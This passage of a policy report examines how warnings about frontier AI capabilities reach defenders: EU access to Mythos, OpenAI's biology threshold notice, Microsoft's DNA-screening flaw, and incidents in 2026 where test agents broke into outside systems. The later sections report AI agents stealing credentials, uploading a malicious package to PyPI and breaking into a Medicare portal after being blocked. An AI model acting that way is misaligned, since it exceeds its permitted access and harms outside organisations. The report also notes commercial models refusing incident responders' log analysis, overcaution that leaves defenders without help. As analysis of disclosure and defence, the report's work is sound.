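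Official warnings can look more independent of one another than they are. In July the EU's three supervisors for banking, insurance and markets (the ESAs) issued a joint statement, *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026). Its references include the systemic risk board's warning, the ECB's letter, an International Monetary Fund blog post and a paper by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA wrote its paper before it had access to Mythos. A bank that received all five documents should not count them as five separate tests of the danger.

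Unlike BaFin and the British authorities, the ECB set a deadline, but it required only a plan from banks by 31 October, 207 days after Anthropic's warning. By then, GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, had been available for anyone to download for about two months. Banks that waited for the ECB's letter before starting work would have missed most of the lead time.

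### Europe's negotiations for access

European banks were under pressure to defend themselves against a model they could not use. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) reported in May that European banks had the same vulnerable software as American banks but lacked the tool for finding its flaws. Talks between the EU and Anthropic had stalled by then.

OpenAI took advantage of the delay. On 11 May it was discussing giving the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to one of its models, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Later that month Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access and more information, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported. By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to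 First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

The two sides had agreed in principle but still had to guarantee "secure access", according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. They also had to settle how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems while European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

The US government then caused a further delay by barring all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general sale, but at first only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

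On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, 156 days after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Neither ENISA nor Britain's AISI got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then ENISA had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

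ENISA got almost no head start on attackers, who had been able to download GLM-5.3 since around the end of August. The access was still useful because Mythos 5 is stronger than Mythos Preview. But it went to an agency, so a Portuguese hospital or a Greek bank benefits only from what ENISA passes on. ENISA and the Commission are working on standard terms for access to advanced models and a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which could help them avoid another negotiation this long.

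### What changed, and what was only announced

Letters, plans and raised risk levels show that officials took the warning seriously, but not that banks now install patches sooner. Figures from late 2026 are mixed for banks, and far less is known about hospitals and utilities.

The European Banking Authority found that banks were already using AI, including the most advanced models, to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026). This is the clearest sign of changed practice, but the newspaper does not report how many banks were doing this or when they started, and some may have begun before April.

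Other figures suggest that many banks still had a lot to do. On 20 November, Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest supervisory review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and given nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. These banks are among the most closely supervised companies in Europe. On 3 December, Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* on calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

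Attack data are also hard to interpret. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), a chapter of the ECB's Financial Stability Review, covers major cyber incidents at euro-area banks from the start of 2025 to September 2026. Malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share of these incidents, and most did little damage, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). That could mean the banks defended themselves well, or that few attackers had yet used the new models against them. The period also includes 15 months before the warning, so a total for the whole period cannot show whether attacks changed in April.

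Two widely quoted increases in attacks came too early for the warning to have caused them. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more AI-enabled attacks in 2025 than in 2024. The governor of Cyprus's central bank cited about 800 publicly disclosed attacks in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the published warning. Suppose a group of hospitals took 63 days to repair a flaw in March and 50 days in September. The warning might explain the 13-day improvement, but so might a new budget agreed the previous year, or news of an attack on a neighbouring hospital. Attackers were also getting faster well before April, which gave organisations another reason to hurry. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the median time between a flaw's disclosure and a usable exploit had dropped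 from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours.

A researcher would need repair times for the same organisations before and after 7 April, and a comparable group that had not heard the warning. Such a group would be hard to find because ministers wrote to every business leader in Britain. It would be more practical to compare organisations that received specific instructions with those that received only a general alert. The ECB's questionnaire could have supplied some of the data on banks in September. The ECB had a sensible reason to postpone it, but supervisors will now have to wait longer to learn whether their letter worked.

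### A bank, a hospital and a volunteer

Suppose a large bank outside Glasswing, a small hospital and the volunteer maintainer of a file-compression library all receive the Mythos Preview system card on the morning of 7 April.

| | Large bank | Small hospital | Volunteer maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deals with it | a security team | one IT manager | the volunteer, after work |
| Code they can repair | the bank's own programs | almost none | the whole library |
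| First useful step | list the systems exposed to the internet | switch on automatic updates | search the library with a public model |
| Main obstacle | suppliers and old systems | money and equipment it may not alter | time |

The bank's team can read the technical post the same day, and within a week it could be searching the bank's own code with a model already on sale. Much of the remaining work depends on others. CNA reports that about a fifth of the incidents in the ECB's data began at outside providers, whose servers a bank cannot patch. Some of the bank's own systems may be so old that staff are unwilling to restart them. The ECB has also advised banks and authorities to prepare for successful attacks, partly by telling customers to keep enough cash in case their bank is affected.

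The hospital's manager can update the office computers that afternoon but has to wait for the manufacturer to update the scanner. The NCSC's advice to replace unsupported systems is sound, but the hospital has probably committed this financial year's budget to other things. In the meantime the manager can put the scanner on a separate network.

Deciding which flaws to repair first is also becoming harder. Many security tools rank flaws by scores from the US National Vulnerability Database. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that submissions to the database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff now analyse only the highest-risk ones. The bank can pay for another source of rankings, but the hospital may not notice that some scores are missing.

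The volunteer can repair the library without anyone's permission, but the system card does not mention the library, and a thorough search with a good model takes time and money the volunteer may not have. A few weeks later, the volunteer may start to receive reports from other people's models, some of them false alarms. The bank and the hospital may both run this library without knowing it, because it comes inside products they buy. Helping the volunteer could therefore protect both, although neither is likely to think of it when planning its security budget. Anthropic's free scanner now offers such help, but it came six months after the warning.

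### The open letter of 27 August

On 27 August more than 100 organisations signed an open letter calling for a joint effort on cyber defence. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the banks Citi and Capital One. The signatories warned of a "limited window", perhaps only months, before AI-enabled attacks became much more common, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*.

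They asked all organisations to prioritise security and replace vulnerable old systems, security companies to keep testing defences against new models, and governments to coordinate and help pay for the work. They asked AI developers, including those who had signed, to provide training, funding and responsible access to their models.

The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* notes that the signatories did not propose specific amounts of funding. Neither outlet mentions dates for their recommendations. Over 100 organisations would have struggled to agree on a single sum, but each could have stated its own contribution. The omission matters most to organisations like the small hospital, which cannot replace its old systems without money.

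The signatories suggested useful ways to measure progress, such as how many organisations have protection and how fast they contain attacks, but without a starting figure and a target date, nobody can tell whether the effort is on course. Several signatories sell the tools they recommend, but that does not make their estimate of the time left wrong. For browser exploits, they probably allowed too much time, since Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at about the same time.

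### Who should have the model first

The argument for limiting access to a small, selected group is that each additional user increases the risk that a stolen account or dishonest employee will put the model in the wrong hands, while partners can pass on much of the benefit as patches. The ECB partly supports this view. It thinks outsourcing to large providers can make banks more resilient, because these providers often have "privileged access" to the most capable models and the expertise to use them. A small bank that rents its systems from one of them gets protection it could not build itself.

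The ECB is also concerned that, because most of those providers are outside the EU, European banks come to depend on foreign companies and, as the June restriction showed, on a foreign government. Its November study warned that unequal access puts even banks with strong security at risk, while AI makes attacks cheaper and defence more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

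Other critics worry more about who gets left until last. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that the people who write open-source software and the programs that run industrial equipment often lack money or access to models like Mythos. The think tank wants governments to pay for finding flaws in open-source code and to expand programmes like Glasswing. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that a coalition of companies give small businesses, open-source projects and local utilities tools, money and technical help. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* criticises the US government for focusing on restricting models when operators of critical infrastructure needed help with their defences.

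Leicht, in *Locked Down*, worries about who will decide which organisations get access. He accepts that the dangers are real and expects governments to limit access regardless of the arguments, but he fears that this will concentrate power in intelligence agencies and political appointees. He would divide control among civilian agencies, the legislature and outside organisations. ENISA's experience supports his concern. A decision in Washington helped to keep this European public body waiting, and the hospitals and banks it serves had no say.

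The case for giving access only to selected organisations was strongest in April, when no attacker was known to have a comparable model. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, keeping Mythos Preview from defenders did much less to hold attackers back. Restricting stronger models such as Mythos 5 still made sense.

Giving every organisation the model would not have solved the hospital's problem, because the hospital could not have repaired any flaws it found in its scanner. Access would have helped the scanner's manufacturer and volunteer maintainers more. The hospital instead needs money and someone to install the patches. Anthropic has moved some way towards this view. When it extended Glasswing in June, it said its longer-term goal was to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and installing the patches, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure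 operators in 15 countries* (2026).

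## Warnings about biological capabilities

A hospital's IT manager could respond to the Mythos warning the same afternoon by switching on automatic updates. A hospital has no equally quick response to a warning that AI models may soon help people make biological weapons. The nearest equivalent to a software update is a vaccine, which scientists have to design and test before companies can mass-produce it. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast.

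Some defences don't depend on knowing the disease in advance. Health agencies can watch for unusual illnesses, and governments can pay to keep vaccine factories ready. Companies that make DNA to order can use *DNA-synthesis screening* to find and refuse dangerous orders. A scientist who wants to study a protein orders the DNA that encodes it, and the company ships a vial within days. Before making the DNA, a company that screens its orders compares the sequence with databases of known toxins and pathogens and checks who the customer is.

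DNA synthesis gives defenders a checkpoint that they lack in cybersecurity. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a nonprofit that works on the safety of biological research, pointed out that a biological threat can do no harm until somebody physically produces it. But fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, according to IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*. Countries have also been slow to regulate synthesis together. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* attributes this to expense and complexity. Some governments also hesitate to put their own companies at a disadvantage.

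Technical details stay dangerous for longer in biology than in software. A description of a software flaw is of little use to an attacker once most users have installed a patch, but a working method for making a pathogen remains useful for as long as people can catch the disease. Developers therefore have good reason to publish less about biology, even though the people who must prepare need more time.

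### OpenAI's notice of June 2025

On 18 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, a level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines a High model as one that could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI wrote that the need for laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier, though not an absolute one. It added that its assessments could not definitively predict misuse and relied on assumptions that were hard to test.

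Most of the notice describes OpenAI's own precautions, such as training models to withhold step-by-step instructions, monitoring for suspicious requests and hiring experts to attack its safeguards. The company held back details that could help people get around the safeguards. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an interviewee says such safeguards have to reach "near perfection".

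OpenAI devoted one paragraph to defences outside its models. It called on the public and private sectors to strengthen DNA-synthesis screening, detect new pathogens earlier, protect infrastructure against biological threats and invest in new biosecurity technology. It did not say which agency or company should do each of these things, by when, or who should pay. It invited selected government researchers and nonprofits to a biodefence summit in July, and it encouraged entrepreneurs to found companies in the field.

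ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs for its user, came out on 17 July, 29 days after the notice. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Even a guest who learned more at the summit would have had at most 16 days before the release, hardly enough time for a health agency to write a funding request.

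A model with the biological capabilities OpenAI warned about may already have been on sale when the warning appeared. Axios reports that Anthropic had taken new precautions with Claude 4 in May because the model might help to spread biological and nuclear threats. If Claude 4 was about as capable as the models OpenAI was describing, outside organisations had no time to prepare beyond whatever Anthropic's safeguards gave them.

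It was uncertain whether any of these models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI writes in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it chose to treat the model as High as a precaution. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for experts to review. OpenAI's choice was sensible, because waiting for proof would have meant selling the model without these protections. But it left outsiders unsure how urgently they needed to act.

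Little public evidence links the notice to any change in outside defences. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent and its safeguards, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, assessed OpenAI's approach. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the company for acting without definitive proof and for publishing a detailed card, but leaves open whether the safeguards will prevent misuse. Both organisations examined OpenAI's precautions, not whether a DNA company or a health ministry was ready.

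By April 2026 the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU had all put forward guidance or legislation on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. OpenAI's notice cannot have prompted all of this, because the US framework dates from 2024. OpenAI did not publish its fuller plan for outside defences, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, until 4 June 2026, 351 days after the notice.

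### A flaw in DNA screening and its repair

A group led by Microsoft handled a more specific biological finding very differently. In October 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of a toxin that screening software failed to recognise. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test their own systems, which missed thousands of the altered versions. All the work was done on computers, and nobody made the toxins.

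Anyone could already download the design tools, so Microsoft could only delay disclosing what they could do. Horvitz and Wittmann first shared a paper privately with a few trusted contacts, including some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the finding the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

The two researchers then borrowed a procedure from computer security. They consulted Microsoft's security chiefs and set up a small emergency team with DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that it could safely tell anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours. It thought such people were already so close to the problem that secrecy would achieve nothing, and that they might as well help.

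According to Wittmann, all the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. That fix dealt with a single toxin, and the team did not know whether it would work for others. The team therefore widened the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses, and improved the software further. The confidential work took ten months in all. Around July 2024, the team described the flaw and the fix to the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA companies, and told them where to get the updated software.

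| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the flaw | a few trusted contacts and two DNA companies |
| within about two weeks | software makers fix it for one toxin | the emergency team |
| about July 2024 | the team shares a broader fix | members of the consortium |
| December 2024 | the team releases a preprint without the sensitive details | the public |
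| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the paper with more of the data | the public, and approved researchers for the rest |

The usual 45-day wait between a software patch and the publication of details would have been too short here. If the team had counted 45 days from the first fix, it would have published around the end of 2023, when screening software could reliably recognise altered versions of only one toxin. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team instead waited until the broader fix was in wide use.

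The arrangement depended on having few organisations to reach. The consortium has just over 40 members in 10 countries, whereas Anthropic's open-source work had involved hundreds of separate projects by May 2026, many run by volunteers. The small number of DNA companies makes the field vulnerable, since a few careless ones could undermine everyone else's screening, but it also makes it possible to warn most of the industry privately. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium and works at Twist, says its members were grateful to receive the warning and the remedy together.

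*‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) points out that some DNA sellers still do not check their orders. The consortium's fix changed nothing for their customers, and only regulation or pressure from buyers is likely to alter that. The US government has tried buyer pressure with its 2024 framework, which would allow researchers to spend federal grants only with companies that screen, but by October 2025 officials were rewriting it.

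### How much the fix improved detection

Before the repair, one screening tool caught about 23% of the altered proteins, according to Ticong, and in some cases tools caught none of the versions of one toxin. Afterwards, the tools caught 72% on average. The difference between these figures does not show how much any one tool improved, because the first is for a single tool and the second is an average across several.

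The 72% also covers altered proteins that would probably not work as toxins, but screening companies care most about those that would. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated more likely to keep working. The team never made the proteins, so it could not say how many of the roughly 3% missed would have been dangerous.

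Later work is somewhat reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory experiments with harmless proteins which suggest that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past updated screening. The team also gave four of the repaired screening tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two did better after their makers upgraded them. The team concluded that repaired tools hold up against the design tools now in wide use.

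It also predicts that this protection will weaken as protein design improves. Screening would then have to predict what a piece of DNA does, and nobody yet has a tool for that ready for daily use. A DNA company can prepare by updating its software now and budgeting for a replacement. It can't learn from the public paper which of the four products to buy, because the team identified them only by number. Naming the weakest product would have helped its customers switch, but it would also have shown attackers which companies to try. Diggans would like researchers to repeat the original study every six months, since the design tools it used were already two years old when *Science* published it.

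Specialists disagree about where to put the next defence. Jaime Yassif of NTI wants safeguards inside the protein-design tools themselves. Wittmann prefers to spread defences across the process of ordering and making biological material, because the same design tool serves good and bad purposes and no protein is bad in itself. Drew Endy of Stanford fears that attention to software flaws will distract governments from secret state weapons programmes. Screening is unlikely to stop a state that can make its own DNA, but the repair is no less useful against other attackers.

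### Who may see the sensitive data

Wittmann says the team spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish. Some of the experts it consulted thought nobody could build defences without the data, while others thought the team should never share such information. The team submitted the paper with sensitive material left out, and the reviewers at *Science* asked to see more of that material.

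The team assessed what an attacker might do with each piece of material and whether publishing it would make that easier than starting from existing tools. This allowed the team to publish more than it had in the preprint. It sorted the rest into tiers by potential harm and gave these to IBBIS for safekeeping.

A university researcher who wants to build a better screening tool, for example, applies to IBBIS with her name, institution and planned work. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application. If it approves, she signs an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality and receives the tier of material she needs. If it refuses, she gets the reasons and can contest them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The rules also provide for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

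Anthropic's hash commitments let outsiders confirm later that the company had held a document. The IBBIS scheme lets qualified outsiders examine the evidence now, so they can find mistakes and build on the work. But it relies on the committee's judgement, and an approved researcher could still leak the files. A public archive would not need a committee, but data released that way could never be withdrawn.

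Publishing more data also made the warning more convincing. Alexanian says biologists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design found even the preprint more persuasive than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity, many of which contained little evidence. If developers leave out every number for fear of helping an attacker, those who must pay for defences may reasonably doubt the danger.

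However, the delay forced developers of new screening methods outside the group to wait 14 months for the preprint and two years for the fuller data. Alexanian's advice for the next case was to "do it faster".

### What a threshold label is worth

Most biological findings that AI developers publish are much less specific than Microsoft's. They are usually *threshold labels*, statements of whether a model has reached a level of danger that the developer defined beforehand.

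OpenAI still used the High label in 2026. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the card for a model specialised in biology, reports that the company is treating the model as High, as it did the general-purpose GPT-5.5. The two models share the label although the specialised one scored 63.2% on a test about real laboratory protocols and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. ChatGPT agent had also received the label in July 2025, without definitive evidence. An outsider therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the danger has grown since then.

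Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, puts the model past CB-1 but not CB-2.

This distinction is somewhat useful to a DNA company. An announcement that a model had crossed CB-1, and so could help people make known weapons, would mainly be a reason to apply existing methods thoroughly. The company's lists of dangerous sequences would still be relevant, but it should expect some dangerous orders from people with less training than before, and it could check new customers more carefully. An announcement that a model had crossed CB-2, and so could help create novel weapons, would be a reason to change methods, because those lists would protect much less and the company would need the new kind of screening that nobody has finished.

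Even so, the company can't tell from the label whether the concern is biological, because both developers put chemical and biological weapons in one category. DNA screening wouldn't stop someone from ordering industrial chemicals. A health agency learns even less, because it can't infer which disease to watch for or which vaccine to stockpile. It can only use the label to argue for general defences, such as better disease surveillance. "CB-2 not reached" also comes without an estimate of when a later model might reach CB-2, which is what an agency with a yearly budget most needs to know.

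Test results can make a label more informative. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-level questions matched to each expert's field. An agency can conclude that advice once available only from specialists is now easier to get, but not that novices can carry out the laboratory work, because answering questions about an experiment is easier than making it succeed.

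Developers could say more without naming a pathogen or a technique. They could state whether a concern is chemical or biological, whether the evidence comes from written questions or from people working in a laboratory, and roughly when they expect a model to reach the next threshold. They could also say whether testers checked if the kind of screening DNA companies use would stop the orders involved, which those companies would want to know.

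AI developers could share more sensitive findings privately with the people able to respond. IBBIS wants to set up a way for them to do this before they publish, and the Microsoft case suggests that it would work when the response is to repair software. A finding about disease surveillance or vaccine supply would be harder to handle this way, because thousands of hospitals and laboratories share that work and no single group could prepare on their behalf.

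## When the finding is that a model has already harmed an outsider

An organisation that hears about a dangerous capability early enough can prepare before anyone uses it, but in 2026 several developers had to report that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The victim of such a break-in has to shut the intruder out, work out what it read or changed, replace any stolen passwords and warn its own customers. Often it can't start until the developer tells it about the break-in, because in most of these cases the victim had noticed nothing.

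### Four dates

An incident has four dates that matter to outsiders. The *event* is the day the model gets into someone else's system. *Detection* is the day the developer's staff realise it. *Notice* is the day they tell the victim, and *publication* is the day everyone else can read about it.

Suppose a model logs in to a clinic's booking system on 1 March. The developer's staff find this in their records on 20 March, tell the clinic on 30 March and publish an account on 15 April. The clinic has gone 29 days without changing its passwords. Better monitoring could have shortened that delay by up to 19 days, and the other 10 passed after the developer knew. Other clinics that use the same booking program don't learn that they should check it until 45 days after the login.

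The table gives the dates for three cases, mostly from the companies' own statements and from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Case | Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to the victim | Publication | Days from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 7 to 9 |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government | 83 |
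| Anthropic and three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 88 to 117 for the earliest |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Most reports date the breach to 18 June, which is correct in American time, but counting from then to 10 September in Australian time gives 84 days instead of 83. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do.

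Other developers have had similar incidents. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) lists Google and Meta among those that have disclosed agents accessing external systems. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Google's case arose in a test of its Gemini model in May. Outsiders first learned of it about four months later from a press report, and Google then confirmed it around 19 September.

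### Hugging Face found the intruder itself

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know whose model the system used. By the time of the announcement, it had fixed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check recent activity on their accounts.

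OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, an alert on 19 July led its staff to look into one of their cybersecurity tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said it had come across the network name of an OpenAI machine in its own investigation.

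Hugging Face had extracted indicators of compromise from its logs but did not include any in its notice of 16 July. If it already had that network name by then, it could have identified the source four days earlier by calling OpenAI privately.

OpenAI had more chances than Hugging Face to act early. On 10 July its agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and the attack began the following day. A warning that evening would have let Hugging Face cancel all 14, but nobody at OpenAI knew the agents had found them. There had been signs for weeks. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to. Around the same time, agents used six exposed tokens to write data to Hugging Face, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity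 test, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes OpenAI's handling of them as a failure to act.

These signs make the date of detection a matter of judgement. The table uses 20 July because that is when OpenAI's staff connected their test with the break-in. A victim might reasonably count from 27 June instead, because a developer that investigates each alarm properly may prevent the harm.

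Hugging Face's staff also had trouble using AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and other victims should expect the same problem. The commercial models they tried first refused because the logs were full of attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but few hospitals have the hardware and expertise to do this. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access scheme, but an organisation under attack needs that access on the first day.

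### One disclosure led to another search

OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the end of the second day they had identified three incidents, in which three different Claude models had broken into three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months before it had a reason to look.

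The three break-ins differed in how much they exposed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name happened to match a fictional target's. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, including one belonging to a security company. The model stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

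The models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and accessing pages that required no login, so an ordinary criminal could have got in the same way. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so until 27 July they had no particular reason to change those passwords or close those pages.

Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and sent its notices the following Monday. A company whose credentials had been stolen might have preferred a call over the weekend, but the delay was short compared with the months that had already passed. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to contact the third organisation. It could have published the organisation's name in the hope that someone there would see it, but that would also have shown attackers where to find a poorly protected application.

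OpenAI also kept searching after the Hugging Face attack, and its review found the Medicare breach and many others. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It was spending over $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* adds that the review covers tests back to November 2025. After the Australian case became public, Anthropic told the country's parliament that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar incidents there and found none.

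This sequence is a good reason to publish an incident even after the developer has told the victim. By 20 July Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, and the two companies could have dealt with the rest in private. Anthropic would then have had no prompt to start its review on 23 July, and its three victims would probably have remained unaware for longer.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its attempt to get information. The portal held health spending totals and no patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

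The weakness the agent found was more serious than the agent's access to the data, because anyone could run commands on the server through its public page, without an account or password. The agent used the weakness to read internal files and create a small test file on the server. A criminal could have used it too while it remained unfixed.

The Australian public heard about the breach 97 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the documents tabled in parliament as a timeline, which is detailed enough to divide those 97 days fairly exactly.

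| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | nobody had recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew, Australia did not |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | the Australian government investigated and prepared its announcement |

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August at the latest, so the first period may be shorter and the second longer.

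The 29 days are the hardest to defend because, if OpenAI knew by 12 August how its agent had got in, one message would have been enough for Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, to take the portal offline. The agency closed the portal once it knew, and moved the data to more secure systems. Its monitoring had missed the intrusion, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

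The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

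The choice of inbox was partly to blame. It is a normal place to report a flaw, and OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", although it was also reporting that its own agent had broken in. A security team that receives many reports of possible flaws will sort them by apparent urgency. A developer reporting a break-in needs to phone someone who can make decisions and write a subject line that no one could mistake for a routine bug report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable.

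### What outsiders could check

A public notice helps other organisations most when they can compare it with their own systems. Hugging Face's notice was reasonably good for this, especially after the company added a technical timeline on 27 July. The security company Elastic matched each stage of the attack to alerts its customers could switch on the same day. Elastic was advertising its product, but companies using other products could still see from the timeline what their own alerts should catch. OpenAI also told the software's makers about the previously unknown flaws its agents had exploited, so that other users could eventually get patches.

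Anthropic's notice gave readers less to search for. Anthropic sent the relevant indicators to PyPI's staff, but it did not publish the name of the package that Mythos 5 had put on the registry or identify the owners of the other 14 systems that ran it. A company that installs Python software automatically could read the notice and still not know whether any of those systems were its own. Anthropic could probably have published the name without much risk, because PyPI had already removed the package and the name would have been of little use to an attacker. The case for withholding most transcripts is stronger. Anthropic said it did so to protect the organisations involved, and the transcripts show how to get into their systems.

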